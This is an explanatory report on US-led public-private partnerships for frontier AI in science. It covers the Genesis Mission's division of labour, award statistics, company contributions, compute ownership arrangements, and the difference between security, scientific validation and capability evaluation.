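# Public-private partnerships for government-funded frontier AI research, and how to build in security and validation from the start

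## What these partnerships are and why governments enter them

In a public-private partnership for frontier AI research, public and private bodies jointly run publicly funded research on or with the most capable general-purpose AI models. Research *on* these models includes training one on a government's scientific data. Research *with* them uses a finished model as a tool, for instance to choose which of ten thousand candidate alloys a laboratory should melt first. The Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI that the Department of Energy (DOE) has led since November 2025, does both.

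Buying AI differs from entering a research partnership. An agency that pays for chatbot subscriptions gets a finished product at a known price, and neither side expects to share in what the other learns. In a research partnership, nobody knows the result beforehand. Each side contributes things that have no list price, such as unpublished measurements or early access to a model, and each wants a say over the results. The distinction can blur when companies donate their products. Companies have committed $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, they are giving it as in-kind contributions, meaning goods and services instead of money. These include computing, model access and tokens (the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model). A laboratory that only uses donated tokens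 is closer to a customer than to a partner.

Regulation also differs in that it binds companies whether or not they agree, while a partnership binds only those who join, and only for the work they do in it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) describe the resulting gap in their paper *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*. Federal rules clearly cover federally funded research, they write, but it is much less clear what happens when a private scientist takes a federal model or dataset and does the laboratory work independently.

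### What each partner has and lacks

National laboratories are research laboratories that DOE owns and that contractors, such as universities or companies, run in nearly all cases. There are 17 of them, with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and other staff, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a bill archived by AGORA. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies two things these laboratories can offer an AI developer: decades of archived scientific data and the ability to make new data. Their supercomputers, such as Venado and El Capitan, simulate nuclear reactions or the decay of materials at scales that CSIS considers unmatched elsewhere.

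The laboratories do not have their own frontier model, and much of their data is not ready to train one. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that preparing the data still takes "a huge amount of effort" and that a dataset is not ready for AI just because it can be downloaded.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the models, chips and engineers but lack test reactors and a long archive of materials tests. CSIS argues that they are also running short of good training data, and quotes the Nobel laureate David Baker on his success in protein design: "It's not just the methods, it's the data."

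The companies' need for laboratory data is plausible for scientific models but unproven for general ones. Data from simulations of radiation damage, for example, might greatly improve a materials model but do nothing for a general chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites projections that developers could exhaust the available data between 2026 and 2032, but it also describes good results from cleaning and pruning the data they already have.

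Universities train the researchers whom everyone else hires, and MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, a report on a November 2026 event with Gil and two laboratory directors, describes this as their main contribution. They also have deep expertise in particular sciences, but few can afford the computing to train a leading model. Some also run national laboratories, so a university may be both a research partner and the operator of a government site in the same project.

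### The national laboratory as an older partnership

A national laboratory is already a public-private arrangement before an AI company becomes involved. This arrangement is usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated". According to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the government defines its needs, pays for the work and owns the facilities, while the contractor operates the facilities and works with the government on solutions.

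The form dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. At what is now Los Alamos, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. Congress carried the model into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that under current contracts, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. Iowa State University runs Ames Laboratory on these terms, and Stanford University runs SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California.

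Governments accept this complication largely to make hiring easier. Many federal restrictions on pay and recruitment do not apply to contractors' staff, according to Gallo (2026) in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report on the legal category that includes 16 DOE-sponsored centres. Contracts run for up to five years and agencies can renew them repeatedly, which lets a laboratory keep specialists for their whole careers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since the 1960s.

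The category also carries privileges and duties that matter to an AI company. A centre of this kind may see sensitive government data and other firms' proprietary data beyond what an ordinary contractor sees. In return, it must act objectively, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities fully to the sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. A developer can therefore show the centre confidential material with some assurance that the centre will not become a competitor. However, Gallo notes that the ban on competing does not extend to the centre's parent organisation or the parent's other subsidiaries.

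The model's record is mixed. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, put DOE's contract management on its high-risk list in the early 1990s and still keeps part of it there. Other critics say DOE supervises too much. In a 2013 report that Gallo quotes, three think tanks from across the political range objected that a long chain of DOE officials was approving in advance decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers. Both criticisms can be right, so an AI company that joins such a laboratory should expect to wait for DOE approvals but should not take them as proof that security is good.

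### Why the state no longer leads

In the Manhattan Project, the government commissioned the technology, paid for it and owned the results. CSIS places microprocessors, the internet and space exploration in the same broad tradition of development under the defence department. Frontier AI, by contrast, came from private firms seeking commercial customers.

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, and academia produced one. Five more came from industry and academia together, and two from other sources. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but no plausible change to the selection would close a gap of that size. Ownership of AI supercomputers has also shifted toward industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about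 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Public bodies can still rent private machines through cloud services, so their access has fallen less than their share of ownership.

A government that wants frontier AI for its science can buy it, build it or share the work. Buying is quick, but a customer sees only what the seller chooses to disclose. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. A laboratory that wants to adapt a model to restricted data, or to find out why it fails on certain kinds of problem, may need more access than a customer gets.

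Building would give the government full control, but Congress has not offered to fund it. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money keeps the Mission from achieving as much as it should, and that this is one reason partnerships matter.

Sharing the work saves public money and gives each side something it could not easily produce itself. It also makes a public programme depend on firms that have other customers and priorities, and CSIS warns that every added partner gives an attacker another way in.

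Under federal procurement rules, an agency may set up a contractor-operated research centre only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The rule was not written for AI, but it is a useful test of who should do the work. By that test, the government should leave training general-purpose models in 2026 to the companies, while simulating nuclear weapons and irradiating new fuels still belong in the laboratories. The case for partnership is strongest where a project needs both kinds of work.

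### How the Genesis Mission began

Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law, enacted on 4 July 2025, gave DOE $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, for what its heading calls "transformational artificial intelligence models" (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, 2025). The Secretary of Energy must mobilise the national laboratories to work with US industry on cleaning and structuring DOE's scientific data for AI, and must start seed efforts for "self-improving" models built on that data. DOE must then provide the models to scientists through an "American science cloud", a shared system of government, academic and private computing.

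CSIS interprets "self-improving" as a cycle in which discoveries at the laboratories train a model, the model helps design the next experiments, and the results train it again. The term sounds more alarming than this use of it.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out, and directs the Secretary to establish the American Science and Security Platform. The Platform is to bring together six things:

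- high-performance computing, both laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud services;
- frameworks for AI modelling and analysis, including AI agents that explore designs and automate work;
- computational tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences;
- secure access to federal, proprietary, open and synthetic datasets;
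- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" platform. A model proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory or a simulation carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next experiment.

Sokhansanj and Arnold stress that an executive order cannot create money or legal authority. They add that the order never mentions Section 50404, although DOE's tasks under the two are very similar. DOE paid for the early work from existing funds. In *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, it announced over $320 million in awards, from the budget law and other appropriations, for the American Science Cloud and a consortium to build the models. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed the Mission's funding for fiscal year 2027. A Senate committee's draft would cap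 it at about $468 million, less than a fifth of what companies say they will contribute in kind.

The term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in recent DOE documents may mislead readers. Federal agencies have used it in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing legal definition of AI and does not imply that any system surpasses human beings.

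### Security, scientific validation and capability evaluation

Planners of these projects often speak of making the AI "safe" or "trusted", terms that cover three separate checks. Security means keeping data, machines and model weights away from people who should not have them. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Scientific validation means checking that a model's output matches reality, within a stated error, for a stated use. Capability evaluation means testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example in a cyber attack or in biology.

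An example from nuclear engineering shows how they can differ. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a Genesis project with 32 partners that will apply AI to nuclear energy from plant design to operation. Suppose a model in a project like this proposes a new alloy for cladding, the metal tube that holds reactor fuel. The model predicts that the alloy will swell by 1% over its working life, give or take 0.3 percentage points. These figures and the cases that follow are illustrative.

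A project can keep its model secure and still fail validation. Suppose the laboratory keeps the model on well-guarded machines and nobody steals anything, but engineers then take samples out of a test reactor and find that they have swollen by 6%, contradicting the model's prediction. Better encryption would not have prevented that error.

If the samples swell by 1.1%, as predicted, the alloy is good and the project passes validation. It still fails the capability evaluation if evaluators ask the same model to plan an attack on a power plant's control system and it produces a plan that works. Security alone fails if the model is accurate and of no use to an attacker, but an outsider uses a partner's stolen password to copy the weights and the unpublished test data.

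Each check needs different people, because a network engineer cannot judge swelling and a metallurgist has no particular skill at provoking a model into dangerous answers. The results also become outdated at different rates. Validation of the cladding prediction covers that alloy family under those reactor conditions, so the prediction has to be validated again for a hotter reactor even if nobody has changed the model. Retraining the model can change what it is able to do for an attacker without any change to the alloy.

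Executive Order 14363 requires DOE to operate the Platform under security rules that cover classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, and to set standards for outside users. It does not require anyone to validate a model's scientific output before others rely on it, or to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Other federal rules may require some of this work, but partners who want either check have to write it into the project themselves.

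## Dividing the work among government laboratories, AI developers and universities

A joint research project has six tasks to assign: choosing the problem, supplying the data, training or adapting a model, running experiments, checking the results and training people. Several partners may share a task, but they should agree before work begins which one is responsible for it. For the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy groups the national laboratories' contribution into five teams, for data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and public-private partnerships, but has no separate team for checking results or training people.

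### Who should do what

The funding agency should choose the broad problems, because it answers for the public money. The scientists who will use the results are better placed to choose individual projects. The Department of Energy (DOE) does roughly this. It has set more than two dozen national challenges, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*, and research teams propose projects under them. One challenge is to improve particle accelerators, which DOE justifies by citing its collection of these machines, one of the largest in the world, along with its years of operating data and the staff to use them.

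An AI developer choosing research problems alone would have reason to prefer those with plentiful public data and results that can be scored quickly, because its model would look good on them. Laboratories are biased towards problems that suit the machines they already own. MeriTalk reported that Paul Kearns, the director of Argonne National Laboratory, asked companies in November 2026 to bring the laboratories their toughest problems. If companies do so, the laboratories' bias should shrink.

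The partner that made the measurements should supply the data, because it knows which detector was faulty in which month. In the Genesis Mission, this is usually a laboratory. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) does much of the data preparation. ModCon builds the Mission's shared models and is separate from the Genesis Mission Consortium, which companies join. Berkeley Lab's *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with the Genesis Mission's ModCon* describes "data detectives" who find datasets and work out what they contain, and software agents that convert raw data into a form usable for training. A developer that cleaned the same data without such help might delete a real but odd result as noise, or train a model on readings from a badly calibrated instrument.

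Frontier developers should train the general-purpose models, but a developer and a laboratory should work together to adapt one to a particular science. Without the laboratory, the developer may not notice that the model's answers break a law of physics. The laboratory may build its tools around a model that is out of date within a year if it works alone.

The organization that operates an instrument should run the experiments on it, even those an AI system proposes, because its staff must deal with the consequences if someone is hurt or a magnet burns out. The operator may be a company, such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building its own fusion machine.

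Checking a model's results requires a partner that did not build the model and can measure what it predicted. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads AXIS, a Genesis project on extracting rare-earth elements, with Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a partner. The project has a sensible plan for checking results. AI models will propose molecules that should bind to particular rare-earth ions, and laboratory experiments and neutron measurements will test whether they do, according to Oak Ridge's account in The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.

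In ModCon, by contrast, one team develops the core AI methods and also builds the Genesis Mission Proving Ground, a set of tests for models and AI agents. Stefan Wild of Berkeley Lab leads both the team and its testing work. Combining these jobs is reasonable during development, when the people writing the tests need to understand the models. But someone from another team should check a result before anyone relies on it outside the project.

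Universities are well suited to training people because they already teach, while companies tend to train researchers on their own products. The Mission's first-stage awards are a poor fit for this task because they last nine months, according to Florida State University, and a doctorate takes several years. A university that trains students through such a project will need other funding to keep them after the award ends.

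### Signing a memorandum of understanding

An organisation can join the Mission in three ways. The one that requires the least commitment is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intent to cooperate that usually carries no binding duties or money. DOE can start the process with a request for information, which asks outside organisations what they could offer. If an organisation replies and both sides are interested, they sign an MOU.

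DOE announced the first 24 MOUs on 18 December 2025. Some signatories had answered a request for information and others already had related projects with DOE or its laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). They included the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the chip designers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and several cloud companies, but no universities. DOE said any products made for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean they do not depend on one supplier's chip or system design.

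Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called the 24 agreements "new research partnerships". DOE described the signatories as organisations "interested in collaborating", which better describes what an MOU establishes. A signed MOU suggests that the two sides are talking, but evidence of joint work has to come from elsewhere.

### Joining the Consortium

DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February 2026 as a standing membership body. TechWerx, an intermediary that helps DOE find and manage outside partners, administers it, and the research organisation RTI International operates TechWerx. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026) lists four working groups:

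- building AI models and validating them;
- combining datasets and setting standards for them;
- supercomputers and cloud services;
- robots and other automated equipment.

The first of these again combines building and checking. That does little harm in a discussion group, and may help if it makes developers think about validation early.

The Consortium mainly helps members find partners. It matches members with one another, publicises funding calls, arranges agreements, tracks projects and holds meetings where companies can show their technology. In return, members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens, technical expertise or other support, according to a Department of Energy presentation. Because this is only a stated intention, a project that depends on a member's computing time needs a firmer promise in its own agreement.

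Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems and tests them, signed an MOU earlier in 2026 and joined the Consortium in July, as FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium* reported. It offers to prepare data, develop AI agents and create benchmarks for evaluating them. A project could sensibly use it for any of these, but should avoid having it both build an agent and write the test that the agent must pass.

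The Consortium's number of members is unclear. In November 2026 Gil said that the Mission's projects had brought together "more than 70 institutions", according to MeriTalk, but DOE had already counted 342 in the July awards alone. Gil may have been referring to the Consortium's members, although he did not say so.

### Competing for an award

Of the three routes, only the competitive awards bring federal research money. DOE opened its $293 million call on 17 March 2026, with two kinds of award. Phase I funds small projects that try out a way of using AI in research and evaluate whether it speeds up discovery or improves predictions. Phase II funds larger projects that involve several institutions and run for several years.

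The cover page of the Department of Energy (DOE) call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), gives 28 April as the deadline for Phase I applications. Teams going straight to Phase II had to send a letter of intent by that date and a full application by 19 May. Large teams had to include a private partner, while DOE encouraged but did not require small teams to find one (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). An earlier FedScoop report that every team needed a laboratory, a company and a university appears to be wrong, since MIT, which won several awards, describes the rule as "academia, industry, and/or the national laboratories".

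The Department of Energy (DOE) received more than 5,000 proposals for its Genesis Mission. It announced 278 selections on 22 July, then added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards on 8 October. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the two announcements combined. The extra project is probably GridFM 2.0, a Phase II project that DOE's Office of Electricity funds. Fewer than 6% of proposals succeeded, so it would be risky for a company or university to plan its work around winning an award.

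Selection does not guarantee a team funding. The Department of Energy (DOE) negotiates the terms after selection and can withdraw for any reason, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Funded teams get access to the Platform, including industry partners' models and software and time on the laboratories' supercomputers. DOE then helps them move their work onto it. *Mat3ra at the Genesis Mission Hackathon* (Martynenko, 2026) describes a three-day event at Argonne in October where award teams worked with technical experts to connect their research software to the Platform. Industry participants included Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

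Phase I teams that want to move up to Phase II must apply by 17 December 2026, less than five months after DOE announced the first selections and well before they can finish nine months of work. Showing that an AI system produces an answer in minutes takes less time than showing that the answer is right, so the deadline favours teams that leave the checking until later. DOE could correct for this by asking Phase II applicants how they have tested their results.

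### What companies contribute

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Consortium. According to Wilkinson, Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the others included Anthropic and Google. By November MeriTalk was reporting a total of $2.5 billion.

Company contributions total more than eight times the $293 million in the funding call, but they mainly cover modelling, one of the six tasks. The other five still depend on public money and the partners' own budgets. A computing credit helps a team train or run a model, but it cannot pay a student's stipend, a technician to irradiate a sample or a data specialist to work through old laboratory records. The agreements also have to address how to value these gifts in dollars, which is difficult.

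The contributions are concentrated too. Three companies promised 71% of the October total, and Nvidia and AMD alone promised more than 60%. Both design chips and stand to gain if scientists write software for their products. A project that accepts the credits can still protect itself by checking early that its software also runs on another supplier's machines.

### How one project went from prototype to award

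The accelerator project MOAT-Core is an example of this division of work. A particle accelerator speeds up particles such as electrons and steers them with magnets. At the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator at Berkeley Lab, electrons circling a ring give off ultraviolet light and X-rays that hundreds of experiments use each year. The machine has hundreds of thousands of variables, so skilled operators can take a long time to prepare it for an experiment.

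The project began as one researcher's prototype, according to Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*. An operator types a request in ordinary language, such as a question about the beam's position that day. The assistant finds the relevant variables, retrieves the stored data, writes and runs the analysis, and returns the result. Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* (2026) reports that the assistant also prepared and ran a multi-stage physics experiment, with the set-up done 100 times faster than people could manage alone. That figure comes from the laboratory that built the assistant and covers only the set-up at one machine. It does not show how much time the assistant saved over the whole experiment or whether the science was better.

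In autumn 2025 DOE offered funding at short notice. Berkeley Lab and six other national laboratories wrote a joint proposal across five time zones and submitted it on a Sunday, according to Berkeley Lab's *Proposal Effort Showcases Stewardship Values at Work*. After it succeeded, they spent another weekend on a Field Work Proposal, the document through which DOE funded them. The account gives much of the credit to administrative staff who were used to preparing proposals together. Universities and start-ups often have no such staff, which may be one reason all seven founding members were laboratories.

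The group called itself the Multi-Office Accelerator Team, or MOAT, and started as a small effort within ModCon. Berkeley Lab leads it and created the assistant's software, Osprey, which all seven laboratories now develop together. Fermilab, near Chicago, provides a test accelerator that can run several types of beam. Under the same DOE challenge, Jefferson Lab in Virginia uses AI to predict faults before they interrupt a machine. SLAC in California connects AI agents to its control systems and builds digital twins, computer replicas that follow a real machine's behaviour.

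AI developers have a much smaller part. According to Berkeley Lab, Osprey can use a language model that runs on processors inside an accelerator's control network, or send requests through a secure gateway to an outside model. A laboratory with sensitive equipment can therefore keep everything on site, and one that needs a stronger model can use a company's. This should also make it easier to change suppliers. Berkeley Lab mentions industry partners in the collaboration but does not name them. MOAT expected universities and companies to join as it grew.

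DOE says that the Osprey software is already installed at eight facilities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* says that the laboratories are still deploying it there, and Fermilab describes the tools as being at an early stage. These accounts are compatible if Osprey is running at all eight sites but operators do not yet depend on it.

The October 2026 award expands the project, now called MOAT-Core, to 16 institutions and funds it for several years. DOE gave only a combined total for the 12 new Phase II projects, which averages about $13 million each. The partners will install Osprey at more accelerators, connect it to digital twins and use it to help design new machines, according to Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost*. Designing an accelerator currently takes years of computation and testing.

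The laboratories are responsible for nearly every task in this project, including checking their own software. This is less risky than it sounds when running an accelerator, because operators can immediately measure whether a new setting has improved the beam. That measurement isn't possible for a machine that hasn't been built, so the project will need a stricter outside check as it moves toward design work.

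Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads another of the new Phase II projects and holds most of its tasks. The project is a digital twin of SPARC, the fusion machine the company is building in Massachusetts. The company had arranged the basic division of work in January 2026, nine months before the award. Siemens provides the software that stores the machine's designs, and Nvidia provides software that combines the data with models of the physics, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026). The company will use the twin to run simulations and compare them with results from the real machine. Oak Ridge is a partner in the funded project, which will train fast approximations of slow physics simulations so that operators can plan the next fusion pulse from the control room.

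The company is a sensible choice to lead because it owns the machine and will have the data. But it has raised almost $3 billion from investors, and it had begun the work with Siemens and Nvidia before DOE offered any money for it. DOE should therefore be able to say what the award adds, such as results that other fusion researchers can use.

### Whether universities are equal partners

DOE regularly lists universities alongside laboratories and companies as members of a single national effort. The award lists show how far this is true. The table below combines DOE's July figures with the leaders of October's 12 Phase II projects, as named in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

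| Type of organisation | Institutions taking part (July) | Projects led (July) | New Phase II projects led (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 142 | 168 | 7 |
| National laboratories | 16 | 87 | 4 |
| Companies | 157 | 19 | 1 |
| Nonprofits | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 342 | 278 | 12 |

Universities lead 60% of the July projects and more than half of the new Phase II projects. Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7% of the July projects, so they mostly join teams led by others.

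The picture changes when the count covers each institution's share. The 16 laboratories lead more than five projects each on average, while the 142 universities lead just over one each. The laboratories also have places on many projects that others lead:

- Berkeley Lab leads 13 projects and is a partner in more than 30 others.
- Oak Ridge leads nine and contributes to 32, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*.
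- Brookhaven leads seven and contributes to 30, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026).
- Sandia National Laboratories leads six and is a partner in 17.
- The National Laboratory of the Rockies, in Colorado, leads four and supports eight, according to National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

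Together, these five laboratories lead 39 projects and have well over 100 places on others, although several of the laboratories may be on the same project. A few universities come close to them in the number of projects they lead, with MIT leading six Phase I projects and Penn State three.

A university can also lead several projects and still receive far less money than a laboratory with one large award. The largest award in July, $60 million over three years, went to Idaho National Laboratory's Prometheus project, in which Penn State is a partner. Florida State's Phase I awards total a little over $2.6 million.

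Universities are less present in the Mission's wider arrangements with industry. None signed an MOU in December 2025. DOE's page of partner organisations names 66 companies and other bodies but no university, although DOE says academic institutions belong to the Consortium. The boundary between universities and government facilities is not always clear. Michigan State University, for instance, hosts a DOE-funded accelerator facility that leads one Genesis project with Argonne and takes part in three more, according to the university's *FRIB-led collaboration named U.S. Genesis Mission awardee for AI-powered accelerator research* (2026).

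Universities strongly influence which scientific ideas the Mission tries, particularly in small projects. They have much less control over the resources those projects use, because laboratories hold most of the instruments and data, and companies supply the leading models. A professor who leads a project may still have to wait for a laboratory to grant beam time or a company to renew the project's credits. Before agreeing to lead a project, a university should get written commitments, with dates, for access to data, computers and instruments.

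## Choosing who owns and runs the computers

Few research teams can buy the computers that frontier AI needs, so most rely on a machine that someone else controls. That affects how long they wait to use it, what data they may load and what happens when the chips go out of date. These chips are AI accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

Governments mainly use five arrangements. The table gives their usual terms, though a contract can change any of them.

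| Arrangement and example | Who pays | Who owns | Who operates | Who schedules use | Who bears the risk of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public machine that vendors build (Isambard-AI) | Government | Public body | University or laboratory | Operator or funding body | Government |
| Co-financed machine at a public site (Lux) | Government and company | Depends on the contract | Laboratory | Each side, for its share | Both |
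| Company model on a government machine (OpenAI on Venado) | Government for the machine; terms vary for the model | Government owns the machine, company the model | Laboratory | Laboratory | Government for the machine, both for the model |
| Shared academic pool (NAIRR) | Agencies and donors | Each contributor | Each contributor | Contributors, through a central office | Each contributor |
| Public purchase of time in a commercial data centre (EU gigafactories) | Investors, with public bodies as customers | Companies | Companies | Companies, with a guaranteed public share | Mainly companies |

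### Public machines that companies build

Isambard-AI is Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer. The government paid for the £225 million machine. A centre at the University of Bristol built it with HPE and Nvidia and now runs it. In its first year it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

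The state paid for all of Isambard-AI, so it can decide who uses it. Researchers apply through calls judged on merit, likely impact and national priorities. One route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, according to SETsquared's *Applications open for Bristol's Isambard-AI* (2025). That would keep 100 chips busy for about four days, or all 5,448 chips busy for under two hours. It may be enough to adapt an existing model but is far too little to train a frontier one.

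The government also uses the machine for industrial policy. Companies in its £500 million Sovereign AI fund get dedicated access, as the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* explains. Unless capacity grows, reserving hours for these companies leaves fewer for researchers to win in open calls.

The United States buys machines in a similar way. Dell is building Doudna, with Nvidia chips, for the computing centre at Berkeley Lab, which serves more than 11,000 users. The centre planned to install the full system in late 2026. Dell first delivered a small version with 144 GPUs so that staff could rehearse the installation and test software before the main machine arrived. Other public buyers could do the same to find faults while they are still easy to fix.

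Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, opened to its first users in November 2026 with 4,000 GPUs. It is the centrepiece of a national computing facility of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much university research. It replaces Frontera, which ran for more than seven years, and its designers aimed for ten times Frontera's simulation performance, according to FOX 7 Austin's *UT Austin launches Horizon, the nation’s most powerful academic supercomputer*. Towards the end of a machine's life, a public owner has to work with a system much slower than a new one.

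### Machines that a company helps to pay for

DOE and AMD announced the Lux supercomputer in October 2025, and it opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 16 November 2026. HPE built it, AMD supplied the chips and part of the money, and the laboratory operates it. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is one server with eight accelerators. About half will support the Genesis Mission and the rest will be available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

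TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that AMD's half is for sale, though Oak Ridge's wording would also allow AMD to keep the time for its own engineers. A sale could bring outside customers onto a machine that also runs government projects, so a laboratory negotiating a similar deal should settle who the company's users may be. It should also settle whether each side gets its half every week or only over the whole year, because a yearly split could let the company take the busiest months.

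It is hard to tell whether half is a fair share. According to early Reuters reporting, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, the companies would pay for the hardware and the laboratory would host it. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE", which suggests that public money paid for some of the hardware too. AMD's figure of $1 billion combines private and public money and covers both Lux and a later machine called Discovery.

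A fair split of computing time should count hosting costs as well as the purchase price. Suppose a machine costs $200 million, of which the company pays $120 million. The public laboratory pays the other $80 million, plus $60 million for power and staff over the machine's life. The company has paid 60% of the purchase price, but the laboratory has paid $140 million of the $260 million total, or 54%. Giving each side half the time would then slightly favour the company.

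Lux does show that co-financing can be fast. It had its first users just over a year after it was announced, while Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day, is due in 2028. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Discovery, which will be Oak Ridge's next flagship. Lux is a smaller cluster that scores about a sixth as high as the laboratory's current flagship, Frontier, on the standard speed test.

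In October 2025, DOE, Nvidia and Oracle announced plans for two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and Solstice with 100,000 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). DOE calls the arrangement a public-private partnership, but it is much less clear than at Lux who will own the machines and how the partners will share time on them. ITPro asked Oracle for technical details of its involvement but had received none when it published *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*.

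Equinox is probably late. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that it was due in the first half of 2026. But in AMD's November 2026 announcement, Georgia Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, called Lux "the first major addition to DOE's computing infrastructure" for the Genesis Mission. She probably would not have said this if Equinox, with more than twice as many GPUs as Lux, were already serving scientists at Argonne. Solstice had no public delivery date when DOE announced it. A team that expects time on Equinox or Solstice should have another machine to fall back on.

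### Company models on government machines

In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, an Nvidia-powered supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The government owns the machine, and OpenAI retains its rights in the model. The scientists' data can stay at the laboratory, but the model's weights must be stored on hardware that OpenAI does not own, so each side needs to trust the other.

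The agreement covered "o1 or another o-series model" (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). By August 2025, Venado was running a newer model, o3, on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The loose wording proved useful because an agreement that named only o1 might have forced the laboratory to keep an older model or negotiate again.

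A cloud customer can usually switch to a new model on the day of its release. On a closed network, the old version stays until someone installs a new one. This lets researchers repeat an analysis months later with exactly the same model. But the laboratory and the developer need to agree on how often the developer will offer a replacement, who pays to install it and how long the old version may keep running.

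After Venado moved to the classified network, its focus shifted towards national security work, such as studying the ageing of plutonium, according to ExecutiveGov. Scientists without a clearance cannot use a machine on a classified network, so a laboratory that moves one there needs other computing capacity for its open research.

### Shared pools for academics

Most university teams need only a small part of a supercomputer, and few need it all year. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives them access to machines, data and models that other organisations already have. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. By 2025 it had 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners and had served more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI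 Research Resource Operations Center*.

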